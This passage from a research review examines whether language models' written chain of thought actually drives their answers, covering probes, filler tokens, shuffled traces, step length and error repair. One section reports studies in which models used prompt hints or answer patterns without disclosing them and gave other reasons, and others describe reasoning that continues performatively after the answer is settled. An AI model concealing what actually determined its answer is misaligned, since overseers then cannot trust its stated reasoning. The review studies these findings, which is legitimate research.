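Boppana and colleagues measured the difference in how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the text went on, with 0 meaning the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. A check on a late step of an easy question would therefore often come after the answer was settled.

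Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven sets of problems. After each step, they read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal states, and they treated the answer as settled once that probability passed 30%. By that measure, the internal and written answers agreed in timing on 61.9% of steps. The most common mismatch was text that continued after the internal signal had stopped changing. Replacing that text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more.

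A model's answer may even be readable from its internal state before it starts reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe for yes-or-no questions that compares the model's state just before it reasons with the average states that preceded "yes" and "no" answers. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) write in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that this work found answers the model had committed to in advance and could steer them by changing the internal states.

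Han and colleagues warn, however, that a probe may detect the word a model is about to write rather than its final answer. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its internal state just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified the upcoming name 96.6% of the time. A similar probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

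The pattern reversed when they used Qwen3-8B, MMLU questions and a different kind of probe. The final answer was then much easier to read than the next name, which fits Boppana and colleagues' result. Too many things differed between the two set-ups to tell which one caused the reversal. Forced answers avoid the problem because they record what the model answers at that point.

Some decisions appear to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a probe of a model's choice of action did no better than a text-only baseline for the first three quarters of the reasoning, but was almost perfect at the end. The paper cautions that a probe at the end may simply pick up a conclusion the model has already written.

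Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, give stronger evidence of late decisions. They cut off the last quarter of the reasoning on hard mathematics and science problems, then let the model write a new ending. On one set of olympiad-level science problems, GPT-OSS 120B returned to its original answer 66% of the time when that answer was correct, but only 22% when it was wrong. These figures cover only problems the model solved some of the time, so they overrepresent undecided cases. Still, the ending often determined the answer for GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two models whose reasoning on MMLU-Redux was largely performative.

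### Training on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning text has to be about the problem at all. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of every square that a standard search algorithm had considered, and the solution. For a second training set, they shuffled the logs so that each maze came with another maze's log.

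| Training examples | Solved, mazes without loops | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct log and solution | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Another maze's log and correct solution | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The models trained on shuffled logs never wrote a valid log for the maze they were given, yet they did better than the models trained on correct logs. A program that checked their logs would have rejected every correct solution they produced.

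The irrelevant logs couldn't teach a model how to search a particular maze, so their benefit must come from something else, such as the extra computation that writing a log allows. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning. When they shuffled a small share of the logs, accuracy fell, but it rose again as the share grew.

This shows that a model can learn to solve mazes without meaningful steps, but not that a model trained on correct logs ignores them. Training on shuffled logs encourages a model to take its information from the maze alone, whereas training on correct logs might teach it to use what it writes. On mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct solutions from the model trained on correct logs came with a valid log. In a separate test, this share fell to about half on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

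*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics. Small models trained on partly scrambled reasoning were almost as accurate as models trained on clean reasoning, although none of their written solutions passed verification. The scrambling affected only 10% of the tokens in part of the text, so it may have left many useful values in place. The paper avoids concluding that chains of thought don't matter.

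Its findings about ordinary errors are more worrying for checkpoints. More than half of the invalid solutions passed every format and arithmetic check and failed only because they misused the relationships in the problem. The algebra checker described earlier would miss these mistakes.

A model may also use text that a reader would misunderstand. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from ordinary language. In their example, a small model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They also cite Arun Jose's 2025 finding that removing seemingly nonsensical passages from reasoning considerably reduced performance. A checker that took such passages literally might "correct" text the model needed.

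### Filler that helps without content

Adding dots did not improve the performance of the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use meaningless filler, but only with special training on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that recent large models could benefit from filler without such training. In one of his tests, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

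In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on problems with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplications. None of the seven open-weight models improved clearly on the nested problems, though four gained between three and seven points on multiplication. The gains were small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning.

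In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for computation that the model does not write out. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. When the model had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, its internal states over the filler dots showed the first number, then the second, and finally the sum just before the answer.

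To test whether the model used these states, Brauer and colleagues copied them between problems that asked for a fact plus the same number. In 13% of cases, the model then gave the answer to the problem the states came from, so the states carried content even though the dots themselves had none.

However, this doesn't fully explain why filler helps. In one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, filler helped even when the model couldn't use it to process the question.

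Filler is also a poor substitute for long written reasoning. The dots are the same for every question, so they can't pass a result back to the bottom of the network for further processing, as a written step can. They let the model do more computation in parallel, but the number of steps it can do in sequence is still limited by the network's depth. Brauer and colleagues found that with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers as in a single run without it, but were spread over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

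### Latent codes that the answer ignores

A latent chain can also fail to carry the reasoning. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) examined two earlier systems that compress images of written solutions into latent reasoning. RoT uses continuous vectors, while DLR-SFT uses a fixed set of codes, like the system by Chang and colleagues described above.

| What the model received | RoT | DLR-SFT |
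|---|---|---|
| Its own latent reasoning | 43% | 53% |
| Another problem's latent reasoning | 42% | about 53% |
| Random values | 1% | 52% |
| No latent reasoning | 1% | 51% |

RoT needed some content in the space for reasoning, but reasoning from another problem worked as well as its own. DLR-SFT hardly needed anything there. Its accuracy fell to 1% only when Wei, Jiang and colleagues hid the question from the part that produced the answer. A decoder could still recover intermediate reasoning from DLR-SFT's codes, so the presence of correct steps doesn't show that a model uses them.

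This weakens one piece of evidence for rounding. Chang and colleagues' discrete codes did better than continuous latent methods, but if a system hardly uses its codes, their clean values can't explain its accuracy. Chang and colleagues' best model had further reinforcement learning, which may have changed how much it uses the codes. *CALR* also proposes a training method meant to make answers depend on the latent reasoning.

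### Hints that models use but don't mention

Written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but they gave other reasons for their answers and didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in the prompts of reasoning models. According to Brauer and colleagues, the models often used the hints without mentioning them. In many settings they disclosed a hint less than 20% of the time, but in others far more often.

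These results show that the written reasoning was incomplete, not that it had no effect. A model biased towards (A) may still build an argument in which each written step leads to the next. A step verifier could reject a bad argument for (A), but it couldn't detect a cause that the written steps omit.

### Overwriting a written value

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) give the most direct reply to the sceptics in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to do long multiplication and to find the path through a grid of numbers with the largest sum, by writing down the best total for reaching each square. They then replaced one number in the model's working, much as in the 46 × 13 example, deleted everything after it and let the model continue.

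Changing a written carry from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7 turned the model's result from 59,451 into 59,471, which is what the procedure gives with the wrong carry. The model had used the written value, so a program that caught the error would have prevented the wrong answer.

In 7967 × 1000, researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the correct product. It seems to have copied 7967 instead of assembling the digits it had written. Edits took effect less often in multiplication than in the grid task, and shortcuts like this were the most common reason they failed.

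Zhu and colleagues also removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the training examples, leaving only numbers and symbols. The model still did well, sometimes better than with the full text. Similarly, VITAL's results showed that writing out unimportant words barely helped. Both findings suggest that models depend mainly on the written values. However, Zhu and colleagues' model was small and trained on one fixed procedure per task, and a general model may have more ways to reach an answer without relying on its written steps.

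### Dependence varies with the step, the task and the model

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each step in a chain of thought affects the answer, mainly in mathematics. It finds that only a few steps have much influence, and that they are mixed in with many that have almost none. Checking every step equally would therefore put most of the effort into steps that barely affect the answer.

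Written steps matter more when a model can't get the answer in a single run. Without written working, Zhu and colleagues' model began to struggle with three-digit multiplication, and in Sinha and colleagues' experiments even DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than about six numbers. Beyond such limits, the model needs intermediate results, and the written text is the obvious source. This fits the strong dependence on written steps on AQuA and the gradual progress on GPQA-Diamond.

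As models improve, they can solve harder problems without written steps. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the nested arithmetic problems and 98.5% of the four-digit multiplications with no written steps or filler. The researchers had less control over how this model answered, so selection effects may have influenced the figures. A larger model can therefore do without a written carry that a smaller model needs.

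However, how much written reasoning helps on a task does not reliably show how much the answer depends on it. Li, Yang and colleagues found that written reasoning tended to help most where its timing least matched that of the internal answer. Much of this association came from ProsQA, where the model has to choose between two invented creatures. With only two options, a model could pass their 30% threshold by guessing, long before it had worked out the path. A signal that appears before the written conclusion may therefore be an early guess that the model still tests in later steps, and researchers can check this by editing those steps.

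## How many steps to write

A model that uses every step it writes can still divide the work into a few large steps or many small ones. Small steps are easier to get right, but a solution needs more of them, and each one can introduce an error.

### The addition experiment

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *When More is Less*, using sums in which only the last digit of each total is kept. The model can solve 5 + (4 + ((2 + 1) + 3)) with one addition per step, writing 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 4 + 6 = 0 and 5 + 0 = 5. With two additions per step, it writes (2 + 1) + 3 = 6 and then 5 + (4 + 6) = 5. A marker after the question sets the number of additions per step, so the researchers could compare step sizes on the same problem. They trained versions of GPT-2 with five to nine layers on sums of 12 to 80 additions, with 1 to 12 additions per step.

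Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. It peaked at more steps for longer sums and at fewer steps for models with more layers.

Wu and colleagues explain the curve with two kinds of error. At each step, the model must first pick out the right part of the problem, which goes wrong with probability $\sigma$. It must then calculate the result, which goes wrong with probability $E$. The chance that a chain of $N$ steps gives the right answer is

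$$A(N) = \alpha\,[(1-E)(1-\sigma)]^N$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. This is the independent-error model again, except that the reliability of a step now depends on its size. Adding steps makes each one smaller and so reduces $E$, but it doesn't reduce $\sigma$. A long enough chain will therefore almost certainly fail, however easy its steps are.

In one of their tests, a model solved sums of 24 additions with the following accuracy.

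| Steps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 96% | 95% | 94% | 89% | 68% |

If the steps failed independently, about 0.8% failed in the five-step solutions and 1.6% in the 24-step ones. Steps with a single addition therefore failed more often than steps with five, so arithmetic can't have been the main difficulty. The model probably had trouble finding its place in the sum. The test included no solutions shorter than five steps, so the figures show only the part of the curve where accuracy falls as steps are added. When Wu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, the model came to prefer five steps.

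### A worked trade-off

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a problem has 24 operations, and the model has a 2% chance at each step of copying the wrong part of the problem. Its chance of a calculation error in a step of $t$ operations is $(t/20)^2$. The table also shows a stronger model, whose chance of a calculation error is $(t/40)^2$, and a longer problem of 48 operations, where the original model makes a copying error 4% of the time.

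| Steps | 24 operations | 24 operations, stronger model | 48 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 63% | **84%** | 14% |
| 6 | 69% | 83% | 27% |
| 8 | **71%** | 81% | 34% |
| 12 | 70% | 76% | **38%** |
| 24 | 58% | 61% | 29% |

The original model does best with eight steps of three operations, where the risk of a calculation error (2.25%) is close to the risk of a copying slip. Smaller steps barely reduce the risk of a calculation error and add more copying. The stronger model can do six operations at once with the same 2.25% risk, so it needs only four steps. The longer problem needs more steps, and the best steps are also larger, with four operations instead of three, because each act of copying is riskier. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their longer sums.

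Near the peak, the exact number of steps hardly matters. Anything from 6 to 12 steps gives the original model about a 70% chance of success.

Small steps help in this example because of the squaring, which makes a step of six operations four times as risky as a step of three. If it were only twice as risky, splitting it would gain little. Wu and colleagues assume this proportional risk in their main theorem, where they set $E = T/(NM)$, with $T$ the number of operations and $M$ roughly the most the model can do in one step. Even with perfect copying, the chance of success then can't exceed $e^{-T/M}$, which is 30% for 24 operations and $M = 20$.

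With this error rate, they prove that the best number of steps rises with $T$ and falls with $M$. For other error rates, they prove this only for a lower bound on the best number, so the best number itself may behave differently.

### Larger models and harder questions

Wu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5 models, using the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems. They varied solution length by putting simple, medium or complex worked examples in the prompt, and collected 60 solutions per question. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

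These two numbers are rough because they come from 30 questions per model, and Wu and colleagues counted each line of text as a step and grouped the lengths in fives. A larger model may also do more work in each line. The direction of the change is more convincing, since it also appeared on MMLU science and mathematics questions.

In every model tested, the best length for a chain of thought was longer for harder questions. The correlation between a question's difficulty and its best length was 0.57 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for the others.

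*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) reports the same two trends but attributes them to how models learn. On its account, a short chain can't fit a hard task, while a long one makes a large model more likely to overfit its training data. So the trends alone don't confirm that accumulating errors cause the decline.

Other experiments have found that accuracy rises with length, but not that it later falls. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) compared prompts that asked for reasoning in different styles, such as bullet points, numbers only or Chinese. Accuracy depended mainly on length, with longer reasoning doing better, and each question seemed to need a minimum number of tokens. Many of these prompts asked for compressed reasoning, so the answers may have been too short to reach the length at which accuracy starts to fall.

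### Reasoning as a series of choices

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best length without assuming anything about arithmetic. They treat reasoning as a path through a tree whose leaves are the $N$ possible answers. The model chooses among $m$ branches at each step, whereas a model that answers directly has to choose among all $N$ answers at once.

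The analysis begins with how often a trained network chooses wrongly. Suppose the network learned from $D$ examples, divided evenly among $m$ options, and its inputs vary in $d$ independent ways. With more options, there are fewer examples of each, so a new input tends to be further from the nearest example of the correct option. The options are also closer together, so the network has to make finer distinctions. Each effect contributes a factor of $m^{1/d}$, so the error scales as $m^{2/d}D^{-1/d}$.

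For a direct answer, $m$ is simply $N$. For a chain of steps with $m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_n$ options, the total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step:

$$E_{\text{direct}} = \frac{c\,N^{2/d}}{D^{1/d}} \qquad E_{\text{steps}} \le \frac{c\,\left(m_1^{2/d} + m_2^{2/d} + \cdots + m_n^{2/d}\right)}{D^{1/d}}$$

Because $N$ is the product of all the $m_k$, the error of a direct answer grows with a product of terms, while the error of step-by-step reasoning grows with the sum of the same terms. For a large task, the sum is much smaller.

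If every step has the same number of options, $m$, the chain needs $\ln N / \ln m$ steps. The total error is then proportional to $m^{2/d}\ln N/\ln m$, which is smallest when $m = e^{d/2}$. The best number of steps is therefore $(2/d)\ln N$.

For example, when $d = 4$, a choice among $m$ options has an error proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, and the best number of options is $e^2$, or about 7.4. The table gives relative errors, not percentages.

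| Possible answers | Direct answer | Steps with 8 options | Steps with 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | – | 2.8 (2 steps) |
| 64 | 8.0 | 5.7 (2 steps) | 8.5 (6 steps) |
| 4,096 | 64.0 | 11.3 (4 steps) | 17.0 (12 steps) |

Steps make the smallest task worse because adding two small numbers can give more than multiplying them. Here, $\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2}$ is about 2.8, but $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{2}$ is 2. In general, splitting a direct answer into two equal choices helps only if there are more than $2^d$ possible answers, which is 16 in this example.

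Nadgir and colleagues model extended thinking as a deeper tree in which several paths lead to the same answer. The extra depth makes each choice easier, but it helps only if the original steps had more than $e^{d/2}$ options, and only up to a point. They suggest that stronger models need fewer steps because their internal states capture more of the ways inputs vary, which raises $d$ and lowers $(2/d)\ln N$.

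### Where the tree model may fail

The tree model assumes the network can already identify the plausible next steps and only has to choose among them. Nadgir and colleagues say it may not apply to open-ended work such as creative writing. The model also has no way to correct a wrong choice later, and it compares upper limits on the two errors instead of the errors themselves.

The predicted best number of options is also very sensitive to $d$. In a test on image classification, Nadgir and colleagues' fit gave a $d$ of about 6.5, which would make the best number about 25. They cite an earlier estimate that $d$ is 15 for the same images, which would make the best number of options about 1,800.

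Nadgir and colleagues also tested real models with five prompts, ranging from one that asked for only the important steps to one that asked the model to check every step twice. Qwen2.5-7B made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on GSM8K and MATH-500. DeepSeek-V3 did the same on most groups of AIME problems, but not clearly on the hardest. The prompts changed how much the model checked as well as how much it wrote, and they acknowledge that the results don't prove that a best length exists.

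The model's main weakness is that it accounts for the number of possible answers but not the work needed to choose between them. In Wu and colleagues' sums, the answer is always one of ten digits, whether there are 12 additions or 80. For a given $d$, the tree formula gives the same best number of steps for both, but the measured best number rose as the sums got longer.

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tested these two kinds of difficulty separately. They used ten tasks in which a model has to follow a changing state, such as the positions of shuffled objects, and varied the number of sequential changes and the number of possible states. Averaged over 11 models, the best length correlated at 0.80 with the number of changes and only 0.23 with the number of states. On tasks like these, how much a model should write seems to depend on how many operations must be done in sequence.

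Lee and colleagues also used these two features to predict the best length for new problems. Keeping only answers near the predicted length raised accuracy for most models, by up to about four points.

### Errors that grow with the length of the text

In Wu and colleagues' main formula, the twentieth step is as reliable as the first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that later steps are less reliable because the model's attention, which looks up earlier text, spreads more thinly as the text grows. They propose that the error rate at step $i$ is

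$$\epsilon(i) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\frac{i}{L_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the basic error rate and the second term is the rise with each step. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they estimate a basic rate of 2% and a rise of 0.1 percentage points per step. A constant 2% rate would give a 64% chance of completing 22 steps without an error. With the rise, the chance is only 50%.

They fitted these numbers to results on a puzzle in which the model reorders a row of items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles needing 10 swaps, 34% of those needing 30 and fewer than 10% of those needing more than 50. Across their main set of models, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. Giving the models a program that could solve the puzzles raised accuracy on the longer ones from 17–42% to 76–94%.

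The evidence that attention causes the decline is weaker. Attention became more diffuse as the text grew, and it was more diffuse where accuracy was lower. But diffuseness and accuracy both change with length, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. Guo and colleagues estimate that the diffuseness they measured explains only about 11% of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to weaker attention on the key parts of the text, but they did not measure this.

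To compare their explanation with one in which models simply write chains of the wrong length, they changed the length in three ways.

| Change | Gain in accuracy | Gain they expected if length were the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on solutions of the best length | 0.9 points | at least 5 points |
| Encouraging longer reasoning | 0.6 to 1.2 points | more than 10 points |
| Telling the model the best number of swaps | 3.6 to 6.9 points | – |

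The first two changes produced small gains, which supports the idea of a limit that better lengths can't remove. But Guo and colleagues chose the expected gains, and they say Wu and colleagues never predicted them. In Wu and colleagues' theory, accuracy falls on long problems even at the best length, and encouraging a model to write more could take it past that length. The third change produced an average gain of 5.7 points, enough to meet the threshold set for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning test used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

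A sharper test would keep the step the same and change only the text before it. Sinha and colleagues came close to this with running sums. Accuracy often fell over many turns even when the history contained no errors, which a constant error rate can't explain. But the largest models hardly declined, so the effect varies by model. MAKER starts every move from a fresh prompt and had a steady error rate, which also fits the idea that long text causes some of the errors.

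### Why shorter chains are more often right

Much of the evidence against long reasoning comes from comparing a model's short and long attempts at the same question. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, collected 20 attempts per question from four reasoning models. The table shows the average accuracy on three mathematics contests when they kept the shortest attempt, a random one or the longest.

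| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The largest gap, 34.5 points, may exist because a model that gets stuck keeps generating steps, so cutting long attempts short wouldn't necessarily make them right. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. Most wrong attempts in that study went wrong early and then continued for many more steps, each plausible in itself but based on the original mistake. Most of the extra length came after the error, so it couldn't have caused it.

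Comparing different questions gives the opposite impression, because models write more on harder questions. DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 13,000 tokens on the easiest third of Hassid and colleagues' mathematics questions and 28,400 on the hardest third. Within the hardest third, its correct attempts averaged 23,000 tokens and its wrong ones 31,700. A long chain can therefore indicate a hard question or a failing attempt, and neither correlation shows what would happen if the model wrote less.

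The warning is also stronger for some models than for others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to MATH-500 by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% among the longest tenth. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still got 84.4% of its longest tenth right, a few points below its peak.

Length matters most on questions that a model sometimes gets right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that accuracy on easy questions stays high at almost any length, while accuracy on the hardest stays low. On the questions in between, the best lengths are close to the average length of correct answers or slightly shorter. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that successful and failed programming attempts usually differed by no more than one step on the full set of tasks, but by more on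 the hard ones, where the best length varied between models.

Training experiments provide better evidence of cause. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 problems, using the shortest, a random or the longest of ten solutions to each. Average accuracy across the three contests was 57.9% with the shortest solutions, 56.3% with random ones and 56.0% with the longest. Shorter examples helped slightly, but the difference was much smaller than the gaps between a model's own short and long attempts. Training on the shortest solutions also made the model's reasoning only about 6% shorter than training on random ones did, so the experiment was a weak test of length.

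In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) compared short and long attempts that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired short attempts with ones at least 1.5 times as long, using a language model to confirm that the plans matched. In the unpaired samples from one Qwen3 model, longer attempts tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), but this relationship almost disappeared among attempts with the same plan. For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempts were on average only half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500.

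There were exceptions. Longer attempts were about two points more accurate for models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and almost eight points more accurate on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with no special training in reasoning. Wang and Reid found that restating or elaborating a point in the extra text made no difference to whether the longer attempt won, but text that tested or checked a result was more common in the winning attempts.

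Keeping the plan fixed removes many of the long attempts in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. But it also removes most differences in how the model divides the problem, so the comparison measures the effect of using more words, not more steps. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of more steps more directly by setting the step size themselves in a set of sums, and found that very small steps lowered accuracy.

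## Whether wrong steps are caught and repaired

Most of the calculations so far treat a wrong step as permanent. If models often repair their mistakes, an extra step reduces accuracy by less than those calculations imply, and a long chain can reach the right answer despite errors.

### A chain that can get back on track

Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a chain that is on track slips with probability $s$, and a chain that is off track recovers with probability $r$. If $P_t$ is the chance of being on track after $t$ steps, then

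$$P_{t+1} = (1-s)P_t + r(1-P_t)$$

For a chain that starts on track, this gives

$$P_t = \frac{r}{r+s} + \frac{s}{r+s}(1-r-s)^t$$

If any recovery is possible, the last term shrinks towards zero as the chain gets longer, and the chance of being on track approaches $r/(r+s)$. The table shows what happens when 1% of steps slip.

| Recovery per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
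| None | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 1% | 91% | 68% | 51% |
| 5% | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

Miranda proposes the comparison but reports no results, so these rates are illustrative. Short chains would be a poor test because all four rows are within about six points of each other at ten steps.

The assumption of a constant recovery rate matters a great deal. Suppose that one slip in ten is permanent, perhaps because the model has misread the question and never rechecks it, and that the model recovers from the others at 20% per step. The chance of being on track is then 79% at 200 steps and 37% at 1,000. Success again falls exponentially, as in LeCun's formula, but about a tenth as fast. In a very long chain, the share of errors that are never repaired therefore matters more than how quickly the model repairs the rest.

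### Errors inserted into short solutions

One way to measure recovery is to put an error into a correct solution and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues did this to test whether answers depended on the written text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCoT*, did it to find where errors do the most damage. They either changed one number slightly in a correct GSM8K solution or replaced an operator with its inverse, such as plus with minus, then had Qwen2.5-7B continue from the altered step.

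| Steps in solution | Altered step | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Number | 95.8% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 3 | Number | 95.8% | 66.2% |
| 4 | 4 | Number | 95.8% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 2 | Operator | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| 3 | 3 | Operator | 96.2% | 39.4% |
| 2 | 2 | Operator | 98.9% | 54.9% |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "late-stage fragility" for their finding that later errors do more damage, and suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on. A simpler explanation is that the model has more steps left to repair an early error. In the four-step solutions, an error lowered the score by 51.7 points at the last step, 29.6 points with one step left and 14.6 points with two steps left. Each additional step roughly halved the loss, as would happen if the model had a constant chance of a little under 50% of repairing the error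 at each step.

Even this pattern is somewhat doubtful. The study reports no results for errors inserted at the first step, which would have been the clearest test of early mistakes. Its appendix also gives losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numbers altered at steps 2, 3 and 4. These are very different from the main results, and the study doesn't reconcile them. If the appendix figures are right, later steps repaired almost none of these errors.

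The main results do not contradict Li and colleagues' analysis, in which early mistakes do the most harm when later steps amplify them. GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, so an error that grows tenfold is no worse than one that stays the same size. On such problems, the position of a mistake matters mainly because it affects the chance of repair.

### Wrong first attempts

In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion, that the first step is the decisive one. But they count everything a model writes before the first "Alternatively" as its first step, so their "step" is closer to a whole attempt at the problem.

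One study sampled 64 chains of thought for each of 60 AIME questions and also made the model answer from its first attempt alone. It excluded questions that the model always or never solved. For a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, final accuracy was on average 40 percentage points lower when the first attempt led to a wrong answer than when it led to a correct one. The gap was 43 points on the hardest group of questions and 33 on the easiest.

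To test cause and effect, they placed a finished, correct solution at the start of the model's reasoning, without the sentences that stated its answer. In a second version, they changed the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. They added "Alternatively" to both versions and let the model continue.

| Model | Correct solution at the start | Altered solution at the start |
|---|---|---|
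| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

This comparison overstates the harm an error does, because the unaltered text gives the model nearly everything it needs. The drop includes both the harm from the wrong solution and the loss of the correct one.

Liao and colleagues' benchmark, LaBoR, gives a better estimate because it compares how models perform with and without a wrong first attempt to continue from. It has 53 competition questions, each with a failed attempt by the 7-billion-parameter model, averaging 1,355 tokens. Most of the eight open models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points when they continued from the wrong attempt, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. These losses are modest, even though Liao and colleagues had kept only attempts from which neither of two smaller models recovered. They are also imprecise, because a single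 question changes the score by almost two points.

Models that got better at solving problems did not always get better at recovering from errors. Two 32-billion-parameter models with extra training scored much higher than their base model when given only the question. But when the question came with a wrong first attempt, their scores fell by more than nine points, compared with 3.7 for the base model.

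### Replacing the end of a chain

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 5,000 competition mathematics problems to test whether a weaker model could finish a solution that a stronger one had started well, as it should if the beginning of a chain settles the outcome. They cut solutions written by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model at three points and gave them to two other models to finish, without inserting errors. They chose the cut points by how much of the solution's total uncertainty the Gemma model had already worked through.

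| Share written by the 4B Gemma | 1B Gemma finishes | 8B Llama finishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 47.8% |
| 25% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| 75% | 55.3% | 63.8% |
| All | 68.1% | 68.1% |

The first quarter of a solution raised the small Gemma model's accuracy by only about five points and lowered Llama's by four. The last quarter raised the small Gemma model's accuracy by almost 13 points, more than any other quarter. A good start evidently didn't settle the outcome on these problems, and there were still many chances to go wrong near the end. The experiment can't measure recovery, though, because it doesn't show whether the second model repaired old errors or made new ones.

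Iwase and colleagues came closer to measuring repair by having models rewrite the last quarter of their own reasoning. Across five models and four benchmarks, wrong answers changed between 38% and 86% of the time. The recovery rate may be lower, because a wrong answer can change to another wrong answer.

The old and new endings are both random continuations of the same text, so answers should change from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Suppose the model solves a question a third of the time, and 66% of its right answers reappear, as they did for GPT-OSS 120B on olympiad-level science. The other 34% turn wrong. Wrong answers are twice as common as right ones, so about 17% of wrong answers should turn right. On that benchmark, 78% of wrong answers changed, which suggests, as a rough estimate, that fewer than a quarter of those changes were real recoveries.

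### Hard steps and inherited errors

A late step can also fail because it is hard, even when every earlier step was correct. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes with 967 questions that each need four steps. One question leads from the play *Candida* to its author, Bernard Shaw, and then to Ireland. The model must also work out that seven candidates can form 35 different committees of three. In the last step, it must name the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael.

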